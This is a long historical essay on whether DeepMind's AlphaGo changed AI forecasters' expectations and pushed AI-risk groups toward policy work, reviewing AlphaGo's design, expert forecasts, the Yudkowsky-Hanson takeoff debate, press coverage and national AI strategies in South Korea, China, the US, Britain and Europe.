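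Even so, Bostrom's timelines may have been changing. Early in 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), he began a project on what the AI safety community could do if general AI arrived soon. AlphaGo may have prompted the project, but so could any of the other reasons MIRI gave that spring for expecting general AI sooner.

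## How much AlphaGo told forecasters that they did not already expect

AlphaGo gave the AI-risk groups a good reason to change strategy only if it changed what a well-informed person should have believed about AI. It reached professional strength years before many experts expected, but DeepMind had put far more people and hardware into Go than anyone before it, and most of AlphaGo's methods were familiar. A careful forecaster should have shortened their timelines somewhat, but shorter timelines don't by themselves favour policy work over technical work.

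### How AlphaGo worked

A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. The best earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick games from the current position to the end and favours the moves that lead to more wins. This had taken them to strong amateur level. DeepMind added neural networks, which Silver and colleagues trained in three steps:

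1. A policy network with 13 layers learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions in online games between people. On positions it hadn't seen, it picked the expert's move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of this network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. The improved copy played another 30 million games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each game to train the value network, which estimates who will win. When the team had tried using whole human games, neighbouring positions were so alike that the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge the board.

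During a match, AlphaGo searched repeatedly from the current board. Each time, it followed moves that had done well so far, or that the policy network rated highly and the search had seldom tried. At the end of each line of moves, it averaged two estimates of who was winning, one from the value network and one from a quick game played to the finish. It used the average to update its rating of every move in that line. After searching, it played the move it had explored most. The search used the original policy network, trained on human games, probably because it suggested a wider range of good moves than the improved copy. The program that beat Fan Hui therefore still relied on a large record of human play.

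AlphaGo could run on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, or on a network of machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The networked version played Fan Hui, but even the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, after giving it four free moves at the start. Earlier programs had needed a head start of about three or four moves against people, according to 2016 slides from the University of Alberta, a centre of research on computer games.

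### What people expected of computer Go

Silver and colleagues describe the defeat of a professional as something that people had thought was at least a decade away. Brundage disputed this before the match in Seoul. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the subject, and the forecasts he found varied widely:

- Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early.
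- Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, thought it would take another decade or so.
- Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

Bostrom's forecast was close to Coulom's. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had been gaining about one dan, or amateur rank, a year, and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. This projection assumed the usual rate of progress, so it didn't allow for a sudden increase in spending. Brundage also mentions that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before the announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress.

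On 22 December 2015 Adrian (2015), a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, asked whether a program would defeat a professional Go player during 2016. According to the blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast rose from 30% to 90% on the news about Fan Hui. That is a large change, but the question covered only one year. A 30% chance each year would make a first win more likely than not within two years. The forecasters thought a win was fairly near, and were surprised that it had already happened.

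They were less surprised by the match against Lee Sedol. On another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, 571 people answered *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), and an AlphaGo victory became the favourite on 9 February, a month before the first game. One user gave AlphaGo a 5% chance, doubting that DeepMind could close the gap in five or six months. Go professionals were even more confident that Lee would win. Hyung Gu Lynn, writing when AlphaGo led by two games to none, reported that top players, including Lee himself, had expected an overwhelming human victory.

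The match surprised Go players more than it surprised technology forecasters. Much of the forecasters' surprise had come six weeks earlier, with the January announcement.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, after the match in Seoul. This often-cited survey is not evidence that AlphaGo astonished the field, though it can look like it. Dafoe co-wrote the paper.

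AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked researchers when a program could defeat the best Go players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The question noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within about 18 years. The researchers were estimating when machines would learn Go from as few games as people do, which DeepMind had not attempted with AlphaGo. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) repeats the question, nearly eight years after Lee's defeat.

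The surveyed researchers also estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave it a 50% chance by 2057, later than the medians in earlier surveys, which fell between 2035 and 2050. If AlphaGo had greatly shortened researchers' timelines, one would expect an earlier date.

This is weak evidence that AlphaGo had no effect, because the definition was stricter than before and the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Researchers asked to name a year gave a 50% chance within 40 years, but those asked for the probability within 40 years said 30%. When the questions covered particular jobs first and then all jobs, the median time to a 50% chance was 90 years instead of 40. Differences this large could easily hide a modest effect from AlphaGo.

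Sixty-seven percent of the researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 10% said the opposite. The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. The reported speedup fits the steady spread of deep learning at least as well as it fits a jump in 2016.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Brundage argued that judging AlphaGo's significance requires adjusting for hardware, data and effort. On 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. More hardware raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. Silver and colleagues equate 230 Elo points with roughly one amateur rank, so hardware alone added more than three ranks. At the pace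 Bostrom had noted, about one rank a year, that was over three years of progress.

DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, some of them experts in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. Yet Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen, another Go program, had briefly reached the top amateur ranks in January 2016. Deep learning was improving Go programs quickly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

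Brundage concluded that people should be slightly less impressed than the headlines suggested. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, but said it wasn't obvious whether it beat the trend once its extra resources were properly accounted for, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends. He still took the result as evidence that existing methods could go well past human ability with enough hardware and data, and he called AlphaGo's chances against Lee Sedol "very good".

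Stuart Russell made a similar judgment after the match, telling Conn that in broad outline nothing in the design was radically new. Researchers had assumed that a Go program would have to break the board into parts and analyse them separately, as people do, and Russell had hoped to see that. AlphaGo won without doing so, which suggested to him that "the techniques may be more powerful than we thought". But the result could also mean that Go was easier than people thought, in which case the win wouldn't bring general AI any closer.

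Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs passed human beginners by 1987 and reached superhuman strength in 2017, the year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, so the full climb took more than thirty years. The estimate doesn't isolate the jump of 2015 and 2016, but it shows that a dramatic final advance can follow decades of slow improvement.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what the jump meant

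Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, drew much larger conclusions. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many firms, which would trade pieces of AI software. When Yudkowsky objected that AI companies didn't do this, Hanson answered that they would as the technology improved.

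Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo showed that the technology had improved and that companies still weren't trading with one another. As far as he knew, DeepMind hadn't worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs. In his view, one company with a big insight had "jumped way ahead of everyone else". It then went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in five months. He thought something similar might happen later with more general AI.

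Yudkowsky also argued that human ability is a narrow band that machines pass through quickly, and joked that AI had been about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". Brundage had made the same point more cautiously. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some very strange moves, Yudkowsky added a note that this at least partly invalidated his post, and that people might be able to beat flawed superhuman machines for longer than he had thought.

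The loss affects Yudkowsky's claims about superhuman play more than his claim about one company getting ahead. But it isn't clear how much of DeepMind's lead came from insight, which weakens the second claim. DeepMind took Monte Carlo tree search from other researchers, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and its competitors were adding neural networks at the same time. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a wiki page about the dispute, raises the question of whether there was also a sudden jump inside DeepMind. If AlphaGo improved steadily as DeepMind added staff and chips, the jump that outsiders saw came largely from spending and secrecy.

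The argument resumed in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which used one network both to choose moves and to judge positions (World Economic Forum, 2017). Yudkowsky stressed that the program played better without any of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries. He thought that in Hanson's theory, such accumulated knowledge was an obstacle to rapid gains.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression makes better predictions from data. These tools had never added up to anything like general AI. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a valuable addition, but doubted that it was the last tool needed, or even close to the last.

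Hanson seems right that Go is a poor guide to general ability. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise it as much as its owners can afford, unlike running a company or negotiating a treaty. Yudkowsky still has a point about accumulated knowledge, because people had built up more of it for Go than for almost any other game, and DeepMind turned out not to need it.

The dispute matters for policy because the answer affects whom to influence. If Yudkowsky is right, a few leading projects matter most, and governments may have little warning. Hanson's view implies that many firms will share the lead and regulators will have more time. Yudkowsky was far more impressed by AlphaGo than Hanson was, yet he stayed with technical research.

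### No fire alarm for general AI

In October 2017, Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there would be no fire alarm for general AI. It begins with a 1960s psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works more by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it than by giving them evidence of a fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

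He thought no result in AI would do this before general AI arrived, because even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is far off. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

AlphaGo came closer to being an alarm than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. People around the world heard the news together, but they hadn't agreed beforehand on what a computer's victory at Go would mean. Dafoe had decided for himself what it would mean, and he acted on it. A milestone can thus be an alarm for someone who has decided beforehand to treat it as one, even if most people see it only as news about a board game.

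### How far a 10% belief should move

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a result like AlphaGo can reasonably change someone's timelines. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance to short timelines, meaning general AI within 20 years. Suppose also that a computer had a 40% chance of winning at Go by early 2016 if timelines are short, and a 20% chance if they are long.

Of 1,000 imagined worlds, 100 have short timelines, and a computer wins at Go in 40 of those. The other 900 have long timelines, and a computer wins in 180 of those. A forecaster who sees a computer win knows they are in one of these 220 worlds. Timelines are short in 40 of them, so the forecaster's probability of short timelines should rise from 10% to about 18%.

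Only the ratio between the two chances matters:

| How much likelier the win is if timelines are short | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12% |
| 2 times | 18% |
| 5 times | 36% |

If the chances had been 4% and 2%, the win would have been far more surprising, but the belief would still have risen to only 18%. This is why the rise on Metaculus from 30% to 90% doesn't show that anyone should have changed their timelines much. The right ratio between the two chances is lower for people who had already accounted for the Atari program and the recent progress of other Go programs, because AlphaGo was partly more evidence of the same thing.

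A small change can still matter to someone close to a threshold. A likelihood ratio of two, for example, raises a 6% belief to 11%. But Karnofsky, who gave AI risk a high priority partly because of his 10% estimate, could have found support for that figure before AlphaGo. He cites, with strong reservations, a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which the median answer from prominent AI researchers was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024.

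### From shorter timelines to policy work

Even a large change in timelines doesn't tell a group to work on policy. Almost any work on AI risk looks more valuable if general AI is near, so the group also has to know which kind of work gains more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of each has these values:

| | If timelines are short | If timelines are long | Average at 10% short | Average at 18% short |
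|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 10 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Policy work | 6 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Both averages rise, but policy work's lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. If the chance of short timelines had risen to 36%, technical work would be ahead, by about 6.1 to 5.4. On these assumptions, the more impressive AlphaGo was, the less reason it gave to choose policy. Swapping the labels on the two rows would reverse this conclusion.

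If general AI arrives soon, there are reasonable arguments both for and against working on policy. Treaties may come too late, but so may a new generation of safety researchers, while a few companies could adopt existing precautions quickly if somebody persuaded them. AlphaGo does not help in choosing between these arguments. A group that turned to policy because of AlphaGo must also have believed, for some other reason, that policy work would be useful in the time left.

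### A company in the lead

A better argument for the milestone explanation is based on who won at Go, not on how soon general AI will arrive. A company with a large team, plenty of computing power and an owner that could afford both had beaten every academic, hobbyist and commercial program. If general AI came about in the same way, the groups would need to influence the leading companies and the states that might regulate them or try to catch up. This reason to work on policy should persuade even someone whose timelines hadn't changed.

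Brundage's analysis strengthens the argument, although he was playing the result down. To the extent that AlphaGo's success came from money and staff rather than new ideas, we should expect rich organisations to lead. DeepMind had also kept its success quiet. AlphaGo had beaten a professional in October 2015, while Metaculus users were still giving a 30% chance to a win over a professional in 2016. This secrecy should worry anyone hoping to monitor an agreement between AI developers.

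The AI-risk groups already knew before AlphaGo that companies were leading AI research. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million two years before the match. Karnofsky's list of well-funded labs started since 2010 also includes Google Brain, OpenAI and the labs of Facebook and Baidu, all founded before AlphaGo became public. He quotes a prominent AI researcher who thought that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began in the 1950s. Bostrom's successful 2015 application for the Oxford-Cambridge centre promised policies for "industry leaders" as well as governments.

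In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong wrote almost entirely about states, so the groups' attention shifted toward companies at some point in the next four years. Deep learning began to work in that period, and Google and its competitors spent heavily on it. The earlier milestones and the investment that followed may therefore have influenced whom the groups wanted to reach. AlphaGo came too late to have done so, though it made the focus on companies much easier to explain to people outside the field.

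## Press coverage and government action from 2012 to 2017

Newspapers were already writing more about AI and the possibility of people losing control of it several years before AlphaGo. Most governments published their first general plans for AI in 2016 or later. South Korea clearly acted because of AlphaGo's match in Seoul. The link to the match is weaker elsewhere, because officials had begun similar work earlier or gave other reasons for it. Nearly all of these officials cared more about economic growth than about catastrophe.

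### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied every article that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and the spring of 2016, more than three million. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list it expressed. One of the concerns was "loss of control" of powerful AI systems, as in the *Terminator* films.

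The paper's coverage of AI, as a share of everything it published, fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to rise steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also increased sharply.

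The rise in coverage began three years before AlexNet and more than six years before the match in Seoul, so no deep-learning milestone can have started it. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear. They note that researchers had revived neural networks for language and perception by then, and that a front-page story had covered a meeting at Asilomar where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he may be more inclined than most to see its influence.

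The study can't show how much AlphaGo added, because the data stop about two months after the last game and the charts combine all the articles from each year. It also found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or about eight a year. To avoid missing cases, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs had been counted by mistake.

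Their second source is more useful for this question because it ends before AlphaGo became public. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled newspaper paragraphs to recognise the fear of losing control, then ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear became more common there too, and the trend resembled the newspaper's over the same years. Reddit's users aren't typical of the public, but AlphaGo can't have caused the increase in their posts.

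### Warnings in 2014 and 2015

Famous people's warnings probably explain part of this increase. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, together with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argued in a newspaper article that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. That October, Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested that it needed some regulatory oversight. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

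Fast and Horvitz cite the coverage of Musk's remarks as an example of how public fear can lead to demands for regulation. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues give a short list of things that fed the controversy over AI in popular media. It includes the "alarmist statements" of Hawking and Musk, talk of a new space race, and scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. AlphaGo is not on the list.

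The AI-risk groups had helped produce this attention. Tegmark co-founded FLI, Hawking and Musk were among its advisers, and Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014. Progress in deep learning may also have contributed, since Musk had invested in DeepMind and could follow its work more closely than most people.

Some officials were also taking an interest by then. In May 2014, diplomats in Geneva held an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional arms. The British government's chief scientific adviser devoted the 2014 annual report to innovation and risk, and it included a chapter on existential risk from emerging technologies by FHI's Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead. In July 2015, FLI published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and thousands of AI and robotics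 researchers signed it.

On 7 October 2015, Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at a side event during the UN's 70th General Assembly. Georgia's UN mission organised the event with the UN's crime and justice research institute. Sandberg describes it less exactly, writing that the UN invited Bostrom to address the General Assembly on international security and the emergence of AI. AlphaGo was playing Fan Hui in London that week, but probably nobody in the audience knew.

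Before AlphaGo, a researcher known for warning about superintelligence could get a hearing from diplomats, as the UN side event shows. Side events are minor by UN standards, since they commit no government to anything and many delegates attend out of curiosity.

### What governments had begun before AlphaGo

Most of the governments that acted in 2016 and 2017 already had programmes on AI or on robotics, a neighbouring subject:

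| | Begun before AlphaGo became public | Main steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Exobrain AI project, May 2013 | Investment plan, March 2016; national strategy, December 2016 |
| China | "Internet Plus" guidelines, which included AI, July 2015 | Three-year AI plan, May 2016; national plan, July 2017 |
| United States | National Robotics Initiative, June 2011 | Workshops, May to July 2016; reports, October and December 2016 |
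| Britain | Robotics and autonomous systems strategy, July 2014 | Commons inquiry, March to October 2016 |
| European Parliament | Working group on robotics and AI, January 2015 | Resolution on robotics law, February 2017 |

These dates don't settle how much AlphaGo mattered, because a government can run a small programme for years and then expand it suddenly. The reasons officials gave and how quickly they moved also matter in each case.

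### South Korea

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played their last game on 15 March 2016. Two days later, the South Korean government said it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on the country's AI industry by 2020. Yonhap's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* (2016) describes a "hastily-arranged" meeting that day, where President Park Geun-hye said AlphaGo was a wake-up call about emerging technologies. Park promised a council of about twenty officials and civilian experts to make research spending more productive. Six large companies, including Samsung, Hyundai and Naver, agreed to join a new private research centre.

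South Korea's announcement is the best example of a government responding to a milestone, because it came within days of AlphaGo's win and the president named AlphaGo as the reason. The World Bank's blog also described the science ministry's AI industry strategy as a response to soaring public attention after Lee's defeat.

But the ministries were already planning before that week. On 14 March China News Service, citing South Korean media, reported that the science ministry had set up a five-person team on the AI industry, which had started work the week before. The news service attributed the team to the impact of AlphaGo's first three wins. The third win came only on Saturday, 12 March, so the ministry must have been preparing the team before then, and probably before the first game. The ministry had also intended to publish a large AI industry plan in April. AlphaGo therefore seems to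 have brought the announcement forward by a few weeks. It may also have increased the sum, but the April plan never appeared in its original form, so the sums can't be compared.

ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published as the AlphaGo match was ending, reported that the industry ministry would raise its yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won and form an AI task force. The newspaper expected AlphaGo to trigger government spending, "although it is a bit late". The science ministry was already due to support a new AI research institute in the first half of the year, but the institute did not open until October, according to SPRI, a South Korean institute for software policy.

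South Korea had made a long-term commitment to AI three years before the match. ScienceTimes' *Work Begins on an AI Computer That Communicates with People* (2013) reported a ten-year project called Exobrain, involving 26 research institutions and 107 billion won from government and industry. Its first aim was a program that could compete with people in a quiz. The article pointed to IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions on American television in 2011. Korean officials had evidently been impressed by a public contest between people and a machine before, though Watson was not a product of deep learning.

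Specialists also had policy proposals ready. Kim Byung-woon's *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommended better coordination within government, long-term basic research, support for commercial AI, legal changes and more training. Kim submitted the paper on 15 February, nearly three weeks after the news about Fan Hui but before the match with Lee. In Kingdon's terms, Lee's defeat opened a policy window for these proposals.

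The proposals and the lesson that most officials drew from the match both concerned industry. *Reality check*, an editorial in the *Korea Herald*, acknowledged that AlphaGo had made some Koreans afraid that AI would one day threaten humanity's existence. It called such fears overblown and said the match had shown the public and policymakers how far the country lagged behind in AI. ETNews cited an official estimate that South Korea was 2.6 years behind the most advanced countries.

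ETNews, a Korean trade newspaper, also cited Musk's $10 million investment in AI research at MIT as evidence of fierce competition to lead the field. This was almost certainly his donation to FLI, which Tegmark ran while teaching at MIT. Musk had given the money fourteen months earlier to make AI safer, so the article is a good example of how little control the AI-risk groups had over what people learned from the news.

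More money followed on 10 August 2016, when the new council chose AI as one of five growth engines among its national strategic projects, with a budget of 768 billion won. Lee Dong-wook, of a state institute for science planning, reported that ministries and companies were soon competing fiercely for the funds. Some added AI to existing industries, while others relabelled old projects as AI. Part of the apparent growth in Korean AI research after AlphaGo may therefore have come from this relabelling.

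The World Economic Forum in Davos also influenced Korean policy when it took up the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in January 2016. The term refers to the combined effects of AI, robotics, biotechnology and other new technologies. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, traces the idea's importance in Korean policy to both Davos and the "AlphaGo shock". Kim (2021), in *Promoting the ICT Industry for the future with fears from the past*, argues that political and business elites used the idea to promote the information-technology industry and justify deregulation. If this is right, AlphaGo helped a programme nearly opposite to what someone worried about catastrophic risk would want. The Korean government gave more attention to ethics and trustworthy AI only later.

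Koreans still treat the match as a turning point. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis met Lee again in Seoul and said that their match "signaled the beginning of these incredible advances" (The Korea Times, 2026). In an editorial on the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo shock, Financial News (2026) discussed American and Chinese companies' lead and hoped that Hassabis would support Korea's efforts to catch up. A few months earlier, a columnist in Asia Business Daily had asked why Korea had failed to take full advantage of the "Lee Sedol effect".

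On 27 April 2026, the science ministry launched a forum of 42 experts, chaired by a philosopher, to discuss how AI is changing society. Digital Today reports that the ministry planned the forum for the tenth-anniversary year of the AlphaGo match. In 2016, by contrast, the president and the ministries talked mostly about industry and jobs.

*‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung's government plans to spend that amount on AI, chips and data centres in 2027. The 2016 plan came to roughly 200 billion won a year, about a hundredth as much, although it covered a narrower range. It was a big gesture at the time, but it didn't make AI a dominant national priority on its own.

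### China and the "Sputnik moment"

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

Many Western writers have explained the plan by calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", but accounts differ on which match mattered. When the plan came out, the *New York Times* reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government thought Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 had profoundly affected politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, used the phrase for Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017.

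Ke Jie's match is unlikely to have prompted the plan. The State Council approved the plan about six weeks after the match, which is very little time to draft a strategy covering research, industry, education, defence and law. China's science minister had already told reporters in March 2017 that a national AI plan was coming. The authorities also stopped Chinese media from showing the match live, which seems inconsistent with wanting to rally the nation around it.

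Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible influence, since it came sixteen months before the plan and the claim comes from people who had dealt with the government. But the government was interested in AI before that match too. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed AI project called "China Brain" at the annual meeting of China's political advisory body. That July the State Council issued guidelines on "Internet Plus", its programme for spreading internet technology through the economy, and made AI one of eleven areas for action.

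According to SPRI, China's main economic planning agency and other ministries issued a three-year plan for "Internet Plus" AI in May 2016, two months after the match. As its name suggests, the plan carried out part of the 2015 guidelines, so AlphaGo didn't give the ministries the idea, though it may have made them hurry or ask for more.

In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding, a researcher in FHI's governance programme, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, one of the first detailed English-language studies of Chinese AI policy. Ding placed the 2017 plan among China's earlier science and technology plans, which suggests that it was a large step in a direction the government had already chosen. Sandberg credits the report with debunking several widespread misconceptions about competition between the United States and China.

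Between July 2015 and July 2017, AI in China went from one item on a list of eleven to having its own national strategy. AlphaGo might explain the size of that step. Lee Sedol's defeat came in the middle of this period, but so did the White House's October 2016 reports on AI, which Chinese officials could have read as a sign that their main rival was getting serious. The plan doesn't mention AlphaGo. The professors' testimony is a good reason to think that the match helped, but nobody outside the government can say how much.

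The phrase "Sputnik moment" was dangerous from the AI-risk groups' point of view. If American officials believed that AlphaGo had spurred China on, they had a reason to speed up too, even if the belief was exaggerated.

### The United States

On 3 May 2016, seven weeks after the match in Seoul, the White House announced four public workshops on AI and a new interagency group to follow the subject. The workshops ran from May to July and covered law and governance, AI for social good, safety and control, and the near-term effects on society and the economy. In June, officials also asked for public comments.

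The timing fits the milestone explanation, but AlphaGo was only one of several recent developments that could have prompted the workshops. The White House had spent much of 2014 studying big data and privacy, and self-driving cars were already on public roads. The government report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, dated the current wave of progress from about 2010 and attributed it to more data, better algorithms and faster computers. This suggests that the workshops were a response to deep learning as a whole rather than to any one result.

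The same report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It said the best way to prepare was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while supporting some research on more distant ones. A second report, released the same day, set out priorities for federal research. According to SPRI's summary, the plan had seven strategies, including ones on making AI systems safe and secure, training data, technical standards and the supply of researchers. A third report, in December, was about jobs.

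The research plan did include an idea from the AI-risk groups. Its safety section discussed systems that might eventually improve their own software repeatedly, and called for research on keeping them aligned with human goals. One of the plan's two leaders was Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Matheny, whom Sandberg describes as an FHI alumnus, had joined IARPA in 2009 and become its director in 2015, so at least one person with a background in catastrophic risk was in a position to influence American AI policy before AlphaGo became public.

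On 30 November 2016 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz held a hearing called *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*, the first in Congress on AI in general. The witnesses, most of whom worked on building AI, were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-written the newspaper study; Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Steve Chien of NASA. None of the five AI-risk groups had a witness. OpenAI came closest to representing their concerns, but it was also trying to build advanced AI.

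### Britain and the European Parliament

In late March 2016, days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into robotics and AI. It isn't clear whether the match influenced the choice of subject. The committee could have had other reasons, since the government had named robotics and autonomous systems one of Britain's "eight great technologies" by 2013, and a national strategy for them followed in 2014. But the committee would surely have noticed that DeepMind, a London company, had just become famous.

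The committee's report came out on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House's. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field, but that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin at once, and it recommended a standing commission on AI. The response was more cautious than South Korea's, and it allowed people who worried about the long term to contribute.

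The European Parliament had started much earlier. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, a year before DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat. The EU-funded RoboLaw project had been studying the legal problems of robots since 2012. The questions were practical, such as who should pay when a self-driving car or a surgical robot hurts somebody.

The committee's draft report of May 2016 went much further, warning that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, in a way that might challenge humanity's ability to control its creation and ensure the survival of the species. The resolution that the Parliament passed in February 2017 said only that AI could ultimately surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. One would expect the warning to survive or get stronger if AlphaGo had made politicians more afraid of catastrophe.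 Most of the resolution concerned liability, safety standards, jobs and ethics. The members also asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, and this request attracted much more argument than the sentence about superhuman AI.

### The wave of national strategies

These initiatives were among the first of many. Japan set up a council on AI strategy in April 2016. By early 2020, at least 50 countries had written national AI strategies or were working on them, according to OECD figures cited in *Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021). Most of the strategies came from Europe, North America and the larger Asian economies.

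The same research group analysed 49 AI policy documents that governments, international organisations, consultancies and campaigners in Europe and the United States issued between 2016 and 2018. It reports that the first AI policy documents appeared in 2016. This timing is not strong evidence that AlphaGo was the cause, because the researchers counted only documents about AI policy in general. They left out those on a single subject such as jobs or health, and a text about robots and liability would not necessarily have qualified. Part of the change in 2016 was that officials began to use "artificial intelligence" as the heading for work they had previously done under other names.

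In these documents, many officials presented AI mainly as a source of growth and productivity, and others hoped that it would help with health, education or poverty. They listed many concerns, including privacy, unemployment, inequality, safety and war, and occasionally raised the possibility of catastrophe. A report linked to a cross-party group in the British Parliament, for example, mentioned "potentially catastrophic security threats" alongside technological unemployment and automated decision-making.

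Ulnicane and colleagues also found that the documents' writers were enthusiastic about codes of ethics but attached warnings to almost every mention of regulation, usually that too much of it would harm innovation. Critics cited in the paper suspect companies of promoting voluntary ethics to avoid binding rules. A separate review had counted 84 sets of ethics guidelines by 2019.

Very little of this government action resembled the policies that AI-risk groups had been writing about, such as treaties between rivals, ways to verify compliance and agreements to slow down. Governments mostly wanted to catch up with one another. AlphaGo may have helped start the wave of official interest in AI, but it didn't bring officials much closer to the groups' view of the danger.

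### Who asked the AI-risk groups for advice

FHI had wanted to influence people outside universities from early on. Sandberg writes that its ethos was to go directly to the people who mattered for a given problem, including policymakers, and make them aware of it. He names eight staff members whom the UK Parliament invited to speak over the years, including Bostrom, Dafoe, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence.

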